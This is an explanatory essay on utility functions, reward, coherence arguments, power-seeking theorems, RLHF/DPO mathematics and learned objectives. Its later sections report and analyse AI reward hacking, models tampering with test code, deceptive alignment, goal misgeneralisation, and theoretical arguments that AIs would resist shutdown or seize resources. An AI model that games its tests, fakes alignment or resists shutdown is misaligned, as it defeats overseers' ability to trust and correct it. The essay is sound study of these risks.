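
A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. It always takes whichever of these two options brings the room closer to 68 degrees, so "closeness to 68 degrees" describes its choices well. The same function describes Grace's imaginary maximiser, which builds a mining empire to control the temperature of one room. The two systems differ in the options they choose from and the information they have about the effects of those options, and a utility function includes neither.

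A traditional chess program has a utility function in all three senses. Its designers wrote a formula that scores positions, and the program looks ahead through possible moves and replies and picks the move that leads to the best score it can force. Because the formula covers only the board, the program has no reason to bribe its opponent or buy more computer chips. The second sense fits modern programs less clearly. Stockfish's developers made winning its goal, but its neural network learned to score positions through training.

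The utility function for the twitching robot is useless in practice because we would have to know every twitch before we could write it down. Saying that a chess program tries to win, by contrast, helps predict its moves in positions nobody has seen. So a utility function is a useful description if it is much simpler than a list of the system's behaviour and still predicts what the system will do in new situations.

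Some utility function trivially fits anything a language model does. Experiments can test whether a simple function over outcomes also predicts the model's choices, and some do so by fitting utilities to its answers. Random variation complicates these tests, because a model may give one answer seven times out of ten and a different one the other three, whereas a utility maximiser has no reason to vary its choice unless it values both options equally. The model's designers wrote training objectives, which differ from a utility function in the model itself, and nobody has yet established whether the model uses anything like a utility function when it produces an answer.

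The classic argument requires that a system's choices fit a utility function over future outcomes in the world, across a wide range of options and circumstances. This is a stronger condition than the trivial description, but the designers don't have to have written the function in, and strictly the system doesn't have to represent it internally. A system that reliably steered the world towards more paperclips would be just as dangerous if no part of it stored the number of paperclips. Finding an explicit function inside a system would still be good evidence that the condition holds, because it would give a reason to expect the same aim in new situations.

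### Utility, reward and training loss

Utility ranks outcomes by an agent's own preferences, while reward is a score that designers set up to shape the agent's behaviour. According to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), designers define a reward that leads the agent to achieve their goals if it maximises the total, rather than specifying goals in the agent. For example, they might give an agent in a maze a reward of −1 for each step, so its total is −12 if it finds the exit in 12 steps and −20 if it takes 20. The agent ends up at the exit both times, so a utility function over end states would give both routes the same value.

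The standard total in reinforcement learning is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step, starting with r₀. The discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. As with utility, a single number has no meaning alone. Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences between policies that the rewards express. Doubling every reward in the maze, for example, would leave the best route unchanged.

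Training loss is the error that training reduces. In pretraining, this is the error in predicting the next piece of text. It measures how well the network fits its data and doesn't rank outcomes in the world. A system with the goal of low loss might try to make people write more predictably, but pretraining never strengthens such behaviour, because developers collect the text beforehand and the network's output can't change it.

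If a system chose whatever maximised its expected total reward, both in training and outside it, total reward would be its utility function. We can't tell from the definitions of reward and utility whether training produces such systems, even when the reward comes from a second network that imitates human raters.

### Which goals a reward function can express

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Most reinforcement learning uses *Markov* rewards, which depend only on the current step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tested the hypothesis for rewards of this kind.

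Abel and his colleagues imagine that Alice wants Bob, a learning agent, to do a task. In the simplest version, she divides Bob's possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward function expresses the task if every acceptable policy earns the highest possible expected total reward and every other policy earns less. They prove that for some combinations of task and environment, no Markov reward function expresses the task. They prove the same for tasks that rank policies, or sequences of events, from better to worse.

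A simplified version of their main example has a robot that visits two rooms and presses a red or a blue button in each. Its task is to press different colours. Let the rewards in the first room be a for red and b for blue, and in the second room c for red and d for blue:

| First room | Second room | Acceptable? | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | Yes | a + d |
| Blue | Red | Yes | b + c |
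| Red | Red | No | a + c |
| Blue | Blue | No | b + d |

The two acceptable totals add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both earn more than the unacceptable ones, whatever numbers Alice chooses. Discounting doesn't help, because it only rescales c and d.

This goal is coherent, and a utility function over histories can represent it by assigning 1 if the colours differ and 0 if they match. A Markov reward can't express it here because the reward in the second room can't depend on what happened in the first. It could if the robot's current state included a record of the first button.

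Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which preferences over histories a Markov reward can express. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history, since each step's reward can simply be the change in utility that the step brings. A Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take any two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The difference in utility between them must then change by a factor γ(t) that depends only on t and lies between 0 and 1:

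u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

If preferences satisfy all five axioms, the utility of a step t followed by a history h is r(t) + γ(t)u(h), a discounted sum of rewards. No Markov reward expresses preferences that violate even one axiom. The button task violates the fifth because the robot should prefer blue after red and red after blue, so the first step can reverse the preference between the second steps. The discount factor γ(t) is between 0 and 1, so it can shrink the difference in utility between the second steps but can't reverse it.

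This result turns a vague dispute over Sutton's hypothesis into one about particular axioms, without confirming or refuting the hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives justice and mercy as values that an agent might be unable to compare, which would violate the completeness axiom. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more generally that anyone who accepts the hypothesis must exclude goals with incomparable or incommensurable parts.

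Several scores can describe more goals than one score can. In the button task, Alice could count red presses and blue presses separately and require at least one of each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of acceptable policies, some set of scores can pick it out, provided that the policies don't involve chance. However, such goals violate at least one of the axioms. If Alice required only an average of one press of each colour, a coin toss between red-red and blue-blue would pass, although red-red and blue-blue would each fail.

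Tasks that no single Markov reward function can express are not rare, at least in tiny environments. Abel and his colleagues generated random tasks, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and found inexpressible ones under nearly all the conditions they tried. They also devised an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. But the algorithm requires a complete description of the environment, and they prove that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even when no single reward function expresses it in both. A designer who doesn't know where a system will operate may therefore have no correct reward function to give it.

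Another of their examples is a task that specifies what the agent should do in a state it never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce the same events and earn the same reward. Bowling and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming that goals are about what happens. That assumption is reasonable for many purposes, but people who build a powerful AI may care a great deal about what it would do in a situation that never came up in training, and the rewards it received in training can't show whether it would behave well in that situation.

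## The argument from coherent choice to power-seeking

The classic argument needs a reason to expect that an advanced AI would have a more dangerous kind of utility function than thermostats and twitching robots, which have utility functions of a sort but wouldn't try to take over the world. In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed such a reason. He argued that an agent whose choices don't fit a utility function wastes resources, and that an AI able to improve itself would remove this waste and end up maximising expected utility. It would then protect itself and acquire resources, whatever its goal. Without special precautions, he argued, even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off.

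Yudkowsky defended the first part of this reasoning in later essays and talks. In full, the argument has five steps:

1. An agent whose choices no utility function represents will sometimes give up something it values for nothing.
2. A sufficiently advanced AI will not do this.
3. It will therefore choose as though it maximises expected utility.
4. An agent that maximises expected utility is goal-directed, meaning that it reliably steers towards some outcomes across varied circumstances.
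5. A goal-directed agent will seek power, for almost any goal it might have.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but each of the others requires support of its own.

### What the theorems cover

Yudkowsky described step 1 as the common lesson of a family of mathematical results, often called coherence theorems. The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the results usually cited and concluded that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects a utility function with four axioms, and Leonard Savage's theorem derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences, but neither is about losses. "Dutch book" results show that someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. But these results restrict only beliefs, so a person could obey the laws of probability and still have preferences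 that no utility function represents.

The closest result is the complete class theorem. Roughly, an agent maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities if no other way of responding to observations would do at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. However, the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Shah replied with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for every switch from one possible world to another, and it never loses money through a series of switches that returns it to the world where it started. If it would pay to go from the first world to the second, and from the second to the third, it must demand payment to go from the third back to the first. Thornley answered that this rules out only circular preferences, which is not enough to give the agent a utility function. Shah had already pointed out that his theorem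 also assumes completeness, since the agent has a price for every switch.

By then the two men agreed about the mathematics. Shah thought that the writers Thornley criticised had merely left completeness unstated, as people often do when they put mathematics into English. But Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so if an advanced AI might have incomplete preferences, the money pumps don't show that it would satisfy those axioms.

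### Incomplete preferences

Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they are indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. A single choice doesn't reveal which is the case, since the person has to take something either way, but an observer can often find out by adding small bonuses and watching whether the choices change.

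The egg with the dollar is A, the egg alone is A-minus, and the album is B. The agent prefers A to A-minus but doesn't rank B against either of them. It owns A, and a trader offers it B for A, then A-minus for B. Neither trade goes against the agent's preferences, but if it accepts both, it has lost a dollar and gained nothing.

But the agent doesn't have to accept both trades. Thornley proposes a rule that it never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has traded A for B would then refuse A-minus and keep B. He argues that this rule protects an agent from every money pump that targets incomplete preferences.

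He also shows that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down X to get a later choice between Y and Z. The rule would make it act against its preferences only if it prefers Y to Z but the rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X. In that case, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so an agent that could predict its later choice would have kept X.

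The rule prevents pointless losses, but an agent with a gap can still miss possible gains. An AI might value speed and accuracy, and prefer one option to another only if it is at least as good on both and better on one. Someone will toss a coin to decide which of two changes to offer it. One adds 3 to speed and subtracts 1 from accuracy, and the other adds 3 to accuracy and subtracts 1 from speed. The AI has no preference between accepting and refusing either change by itself. But before the toss, a policy of accepting whichever change comes up adds an average of 1 to both speed and accuracy, so the AI prefers that policy to refusing. If it often adopted such policies, it would behave more and more like an agent whose utility function is the sum of the two scores.

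This is a better reason than the money pump to expect complete preferences, but it assumes that the AI chooses its policies in advance and judges them by averages. Whether gaps would last also matters for safety, because an AI with a gap between staying on and being off would not prefer to give up even a little of something else it values to avoid shutdown.

### Losses in practice

The philosopher Adam Bales examined whether AI would avoid exploitation and concluded that this argument for treating AI as an expected-utility maximiser fails. One difficulty with step 2 is that an inconsistency does no harm until a situation exposes it. An AI could also deal with a money pump by refusing that particular trade. This fix is easy and leaves less reason to make the whole system consistent.

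Defenders of the argument reply that training weakens wasteful habits such as trading in circles, because an AI that does this will score worse than one that stays put in almost any environment that scores later outcomes. Natural selection has done something similar, which would explain why animals mostly behave as though they rank their desires. People are also unlikely to find an inconsistency they can exploit in a system much cleverer than they are, because the system would probably have found it first.

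That makes obvious waste unlikely, at least in situations like those in which the system learned. But training does not select against an inconsistency that never lowers the score, and an advanced system might leave one alone if fixing it took more resources than it saved. The reply also doesn't show that an AI's preferences would be complete, because an AI that followed Thornley's rule would waste nothing.

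### From utility to goals

Shah objects that step 4 doesn't follow even if an advanced AI maximises expected utility. An AI can maximise a utility function over histories without steering towards anything, as the twitching robot shows.

He supports this with a thought experiment. If AI is dangerous, it should still be dangerous in a world where it can predict everything perfectly. In that world it would never face a lottery, so most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms would have nothing to apply to. Little would remain beyond the requirement that preferences be transitive, and nobody could derive human extinction from that.

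The common claim that a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster has a similar weakness. A function could give 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to all others. If it mistakenly gave 1 to a history in which someone stubs a toe, it would be slightly wrong, but the result would be harmless. The paperclip maximiser's function is dangerous specifically because it always gives a higher value to having more of one thing.

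Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, accepted Shah's mathematics but thought he had refuted a claim that Yudkowsky never made. Kosoy took Yudkowsky to mean that if an agent is goal-directed, then expected utility is the right way to model it, which is the converse of step 4. Kosoy also doubted that people could do without goal-directed AI, because protecting the world from other people's dangerous systems would take long-term planning, and the ability to make such plans is almost by definition goal-directedness.

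Shah accepts that advanced AI may well have goals, because developers want systems that get things done. He later came to think goal-directed AI more likely as reinforcement learning with neural networks looked more promising. But he argued that the reason to expect goals has to come from facts about how people build AI, because the theorems don't supply one.

In *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, Ronny Fernandez proposes a definition of goal-directedness that excludes the twitching robot. A system is goal-directed if the best way to predict its behaviour is to treat it as maximising a utility function, as with a chess program. A program that repeatedly prints "twitch" can predict the robot's behaviour. A program that models the whole world and calculates that twitching leads to the history the robot's utility function favours would be much longer and no more accurate.

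Shah answered that many people can best predict their laptops by imagining that the machines want something, yet they needn't worry about a laptop taking over the world. A defender of the definition replied that mice are goal-directed too, and that the danger grows with the capability of the optimiser one has to imagine. That seems right, but the definition is little use for warning about a new AI, because someone would already have to know a good deal about how the AI behaves to find out which description predicts it best.

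### Coherence as a pressure

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, agrees that coherence is logically compatible with any behaviour but argues that it still makes some behaviour more likely. An observer can always find a utility function that fits what a system did, but the system's internal preferences may still conflict, which gives somebody a reason to change the system.

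Her example is an automated assistant that signs its owner up for a gym at $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for going only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than the original $5 bought. The assistant might simply like that sequence of purchases. If it instead prefers better memberships and more money, but weighs them inconsistently from one decision to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards. The assistant or its developers may then correct the inconsistency, or the assistant may lose out to a more consistent competitor.

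Grace expects such corrections to leave a system's preferences close to what they were. If it values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to come to value one exact sequence of trades for its own sake, as a utility function like the twitching robot's would require. Because its choices no longer undo one another, it will have more effect in whatever direction it was already pushing. Greater coherence will therefore usually make a system more strongly goal-directed.

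She doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, since nobody knows how strong the pressure is. After hundreds of thousands of years, humans still make the choices known as the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Removing an 89 per cent chance of $1 million from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so the independence axiom requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to prefer the 11 per cent chance of $1 million too.

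The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that nobody knows what it means for a real system to have internal preferences. Grace suggests in a footnote that something might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This defines preferences by behaviour again, which leaves her reply open to Shah's original objection.

Ngo compared expected utility with the health points in a video game. A character dies when its points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about them, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make little progress. Kokotajlo replied that if theorems showed doctors how to use health points to decide whom to treat first, that would be a huge advance. Ngo granted that they might help with that, but not with building livers. The classic argument uses utility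 mainly to predict what an AI will do, which is closer to Kokotajlo's case. But the predictions are about circumstances that nobody has tested, where it would help to know how the system actually works.

Shah and Grace largely agreed when they discussed her reply. Coherence might turn a system with weak, conflicting goals into one with strong goals, but it doesn't explain why an intelligent system would have goals to begin with. Shah doubted that GPT-3, an early language model, cared about anything. Step 4 therefore also requires the premise that advanced AI will care about outcomes. One reason to accept this premise is that developers increasingly train AI by scoring its results.

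### Why power would be useful

According to step 5, an AI that does care about future outcomes will seek power. This step relies on instrumental convergence, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) divides into three claims. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power. The argument for catastrophe requires the strongest claim, that these agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

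Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An AI might likewise find power useful but have other values that count against seizing it.

Even the first claim is open to dispute. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. If you want to stay dry, you have no such reason to open an umbrella full of holes. Bostrom's argument assumes that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal, so it depends on what "promote" means. Sharadin considers accounts on which an action promotes a goal by making success more probable, and accounts based on how well the action fits the goal. He argues that neither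 kind supports Bostrom's conclusion.

An AI that wants to count the sand in one jar might finish the job with what it already has. Bostrom can reply that even a galaxy's worth of matter would be of some use, because more resources would let the AI check its count again and make an error slightly less likely. If the AI cared only about the probability of counting correctly, it would have some reason to want them. But trying to seize them could also provoke people to switch it off before it finished counting. Which effect is larger depends on how powerful the AI already is.

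Philosophers have also used this kind of reasoning to reach hopeful conclusions. On a common reading of Kant, whatever people want, they will sometimes need help to get it, so they have reason to want a world in which people help one another. But this argument applies to creatures with limited abilities. Bostrom worries about an AI that cooperates while it needs people and stops when it could achieve more without them.

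### Turner's theorem

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a general result about which choices most goals favour. In a toy example, an AI has to decide whether to let people shut it down. Shutdown leads to one end state, while staying on lets it choose among three others. We don't know its utility function, so we draw the utilities of the four end states independently from the same continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to be the best, so shutdown is best one time in four and staying on is best three times in four. If staying on led to 99 end states instead of three, it would be best 99 times in 100.

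The result doesn't depend on one particular distribution. For example, the utilities 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the 4 goes to a state that the AI can reach only by staying on. The general theorem compares two actions that lead to separate sets of futures. If the first set contains a copy of the second with the states renamed, then the first action is better under at least as many assignments as the second.

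Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer change the state it is in, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. In the toy case, if utilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, being shut down has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw, and staying on has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three draws.

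Power in this sense means having good options, which an agent could use to help people. Turner and colleagues went further in their interpretation, writing that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjectured that these agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that they give little argument for the conjecture, and that the danger lies in this accumulation of resources.

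### Counting goals

The figure of three in four is for randomly assigned goals, and its relevance to a real AI is unclear. Thorstad imagines someone who could help an old woman across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If those values were shuffled at random, one of the crimes would have the highest value three times in four, just as staying on did. Yet nobody would conclude that the person had narrowly avoided becoming a criminal, because people don't get their values at random from their upbringing and character.

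Training doesn't assign utilities at random either, and a modest bias can reverse the result. If utilities are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, but training adds 0.5 to the utility of shutdown, then shutdown is best about 73 per cent of the time, up from 25 per cent. Training could just as easily bias utilities the other way, for instance if an AI scored points only for tasks it stayed on to finish. The theorem therefore gives a baseline for an AI whose goals we know nothing about, and we should move away from that baseline as we learn about the AI's training.

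The count also depends on how we divide up the possible futures. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the AI can move between but never leave, where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If we replace the toy case's single shutdown state with nine Dreamland end states, staying on is best in only three cases out of twelve. Either most AIs would choose Dreamland, which would be an easy solution to power-seeking, or they would see that its states are much alike and ignore how many there are. In the second case, we can't infer much from counting states in the original problem.

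This objection is strong against the exact numbers but weaker against the general idea. For many goals, it matters which future an AI brings about in the outside world, but it probably doesn't matter which of nine ways it counts sheep. Staying on would probably still help an AI achieve many goals about the outside world, but we can't turn "many" into a probability by counting.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also asked what follows if an agent's desires are random. He found that instrumental rationality would favour only choices that leave more options open later, preserve the agent's present desires, or leave less to chance. The first two are worrying, because an AI that preserved its options and desires might resist shutdown and correction. But Gallow did not find a general bias towards acquiring resources. Thorstad reports his further point that disempowering people could even reduce the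 agent's options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

### How much power

An earlier theorem deals more directly with taking resources from people. In 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares modelled the universe as a set of regions, with an AI that can move resources between them and wants the highest total utility. If the AI doesn't care what happens in a region, it will take resources from there whenever it can use them to gain utility elsewhere. If it does care, it will still take them when the gain elsewhere is greater than the largest difference that events in the region can make to its utility.

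Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds this unsurprising, because we already knew that an AI with no concern for people would treat them badly. He likewise cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. The model also takes the AI's concern for each region as given. If the AI's designers made it care enough about the region where people live, then under the same mathematics, it would bring resources there from elsewhere.

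But "enough" may be a great deal, because the universe is large and an AI that added up value everywhere might find gains elsewhere that outweighed almost any fixed concern for people. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank differs from a concern with a fixed weight if no sum of money would change his mind. He suggests that developers could build similar limits into an AI by capping its utility, making it averse to risk, or having it ignore any action that people would probably judge catastrophic. Such limits might not hold in a system much more capable than its designers, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not show that they would fail.

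Thorstad also objects that the theorems describe an AI clever enough to overpower humanity but unable to recognise the reasons against doing so. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to test cures for cancer. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, whether it would do this, it refused and said the aim was to save lives and eradicate suffering. This is good evidence that an AI can understand the objection to the plan, but much weaker evidence about what an AI would do given the opportunity.

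## Rewards, policies and goals in machine learning

Theorems about utility maximisers apply to an AI only if training produces a utility maximiser. Developers train language models with scores that look a lot like utilities. They fit a formula to people's judgements about which answers are better, then train the model to give answers that the formula scores highly. Many machine-learning researchers think that people who infer from this that a high score becomes the model's goal misunderstand what the training does.

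### Learning from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good examples. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one, which is often easier than writing an expert answer. After collecting many such choices, the developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict them.

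The predictions usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula. If the reward model gives the two answers rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that a person picks the first is

P(first) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If the reward model gives two options equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is 50 per cent. This rises to 73 per cent if the first option's reward is higher by 1, and to 88 per cent if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

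Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the predictions. Multiplying both by 10 does, since a lead of 2 would become a lead of 20 and make the choice almost certain. Unlike von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which can use any unit, these rewards have a unit that depends on how consistently people choose.

The formula can't distinguish inconsistency from disagreement. If 88 per cent of choices favour the first answer, everyone may slightly prefer it but sometimes pick the second, or 12 per cent of people may firmly prefer the second. The reward model learns the same numbers either way. The formula does worse when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose one person ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The formula fits these preferences best by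 giving all three answers the same reward.

A reward model may also misrepresent what a single person wants. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix what people value for its own sake with what they value as a means. For example, someone comparing computer programs might favour those that come with tests, because tested programs usually work. If the reward model learns to reward the tests themselves, the language model can earn that reward by writing useless ones.

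### The ideal result of training

In the last stage, reinforcement learning changes the language model's policy π to increase

expected reward − β × D(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is the starting model. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the new policy gives. β is the weight of this penalty and has nothing to do with the β in growth models. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model close to the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate. It also preserves variety, because without it the model might give the same high-scoring answer every time.

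Mathematicians can work out exactly which policy is best by this standard. For a prompt x and an answer y, it is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1, so the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β).

Suppose a model has two possible answers to a prompt. It gives answer A, which has a reward of 0, 90 per cent of the time, and answer B, which has a reward of 2, 10 per cent of the time. At β = 1, A's weight is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and B's is 0.1 × e² = 0.74. Dividing each by their sum gives the final probabilities:

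| Answer | Reward | Starting probability | Ideal result at β = 1 | Ideal result at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| B | 2 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.86 |

At β = 1, a perfectly trained model still gives the worse answer more often than the better one. Always giving B, the better answer, would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of log(1/0.1), or about 2.3, for a total of −0.3. This is lower than the 0.2 the model would score if left unchanged. The ideal policy scores 0.49.

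Even the ideal result of this training is therefore a compromise between maximising the reward and staying close to the starting model, with a smaller β giving more weight to the reward. If the starting model gives an answer zero probability, that probability stays at zero however high the reward.

The training objective also doesn't behave like an expected utility. The expected utility of a random mixture is an average of its options' utilities, so it can't be higher than the utility of the best option. But under this objective the mixture scores 0.49, while always giving A scores −0.1 and always giving B scores −0.3. If the model's own preferences matched these scores, they would violate the independence axiom.

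Rafailov and colleagues also turned the formula round to calculate a reward from a policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Developers can use this to train a model directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *FestDPO* (2026), a recent variant of the method, starts from the same optimum. The subtitle of the original paper describes a language model as "secretly a reward model", and in the example above one can recover the reward gap of 2 from the change in probabilities. But the same calculation gives a reward function for almost any change in a model's probabilities, including one caused by randomly damaging the network. Like the twitching robot's utility function, such a reward function doesn't reveal a goal inside the system it describes.

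### Reward as a cause of behaviour

The formula for the optimum describes which answers a well-trained model gives, but not the process inside the network that produces them. The network could be trying to get reward, or it could have learned something else that happens to earn it.

Alexander Turner, who had published a theorem about power a year earlier, argued for the second possibility in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He thinks reinforcement learning probably won't produce systems that care mainly about reward.

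His argument is about policy-gradient methods, the kind of reinforcement learning that developers commonly use for language models. Suppose someone trains a robot to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a reward button whenever it succeeds. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the success, such as recognising rubbish and steering towards the bin.

Later the robot learns that the button causes these changes. It could then press the button itself, but Turner asks why it would, since its training has strengthened computations about rubbish, not about the button. If the robot cares about clearing up rubbish, it even has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would gradually turn it into a robot that presses buttons instead. This is Bostrom's argument that agents protect their goals, but here it leads to a more reassuring conclusion.

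Turner argues that selecting for systems that get high reward need not eventually produce systems that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training favours robots that seek red things as much as robots that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but few people care mainly about that.

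Some reinforcement-learning algorithms have also been proven to eventually find the policy with the highest reward, under certain conditions. Turner says those conditions don't hold in the real world, because the algorithm would have to explore far too widely. An AI that tried every possible action at least once would soon destroy itself.

Turner has since withdrawn part of his argument. He had assumed that a system would learn about reward only after it had acquired other values. But a language model already learns about reward during pretraining, so reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, he says this makes reward-seeking more likely than he thought in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it by itself.

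That later essay is mainly about *reward hacking*, in which models earn high scores in ways their developers didn't intend. For example, a model asked to write a program may write one that only returns the expected test answers. Turner calls this specification gaming and says it doesn't show a desire for reward. He gives more weight to an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, into changing its own reward function. Claude almost never did.

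A reader replied that models such as OpenAI's o3 do seem to want to "solve the task", including by tampering with the code that tests their work. "The task" here is closer to the reward than to what the developers wanted. The reader doubted that o3 would seize control of its reward if it could, but thought that stronger versions of the same tendency could be unsafe for similar reasons. This seems right, since a system willing to do anything to pass a test might be almost as dangerous as one that wanted the reward itself. Turner acknowledges that the two are also hard to tell apart, because different motives can lead to identical behaviour.

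### Learned objectives

A system that doesn't aim at reward may still aim at something else. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between what people optimised a system for and what the system itself optimises, if anything. The paper calls a system an optimiser only if it searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, because although someone designed it to keep water in a bottle, it doesn't search for ways to do so.

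Training is an optimiser in this sense, because it searches for parameters that give good results. It could also produce a network that is itself an optimiser. For example, a network that had to solve thousands of unfamiliar mazes might do better by planning routes than by following fixed rules. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser*. Its internal objective would be a utility function in the strongest of the three senses described earlier, one that the system evaluates before acting.

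Nobody would have chosen this learned objective. Training would keep it if it led to good scores there, whatever it might lead to elsewhere. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a maze in which an agent earns reward for reaching doors, and every door in training is red. The agent might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and it would score the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and red objects of other kinds, it might ignore the doors and skilfully find its way to the red objects.

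Developers would then have two problems to solve. *Outer alignment* is choosing a training objective that matches what they want, and *inner alignment* is getting the system's own objective to match the training objective. In the worst inner alignment failure that Hubinger and colleagues consider, the system understands its training and aims for high scores only as a means to some other goal. They call this *deceptive alignment*, and it would be hard to detect because the system would perform well for as long as doing so served that goal.

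The usual analogy is again with evolution. Plants follow rules that natural selection gave them, but human brains can search for new plans, which is how people built computers. People can also use this ability to act against evolution's "objective", for example by deciding not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as evidence about neural networks. They say the conditions under which training produces an optimiser are very poorly understood. They also assume that internal search leads to coherent objectives, but acknowledge that such search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for them.

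Turner and Hubinger agree that a trained system may not have reward as its goal. It could instead plan around a single other objective, or it could have many learned responses that become active in different situations. The classic argument would apply much more directly to the first kind of system. The argument's second premise, that a capable AI pursues a fixed final goal, could then be true even though no programmer had specified that goal.

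### The CoinRun experiment

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when a system remains capable in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested a case very like the red doors example. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

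Researchers trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels of a video game. The agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

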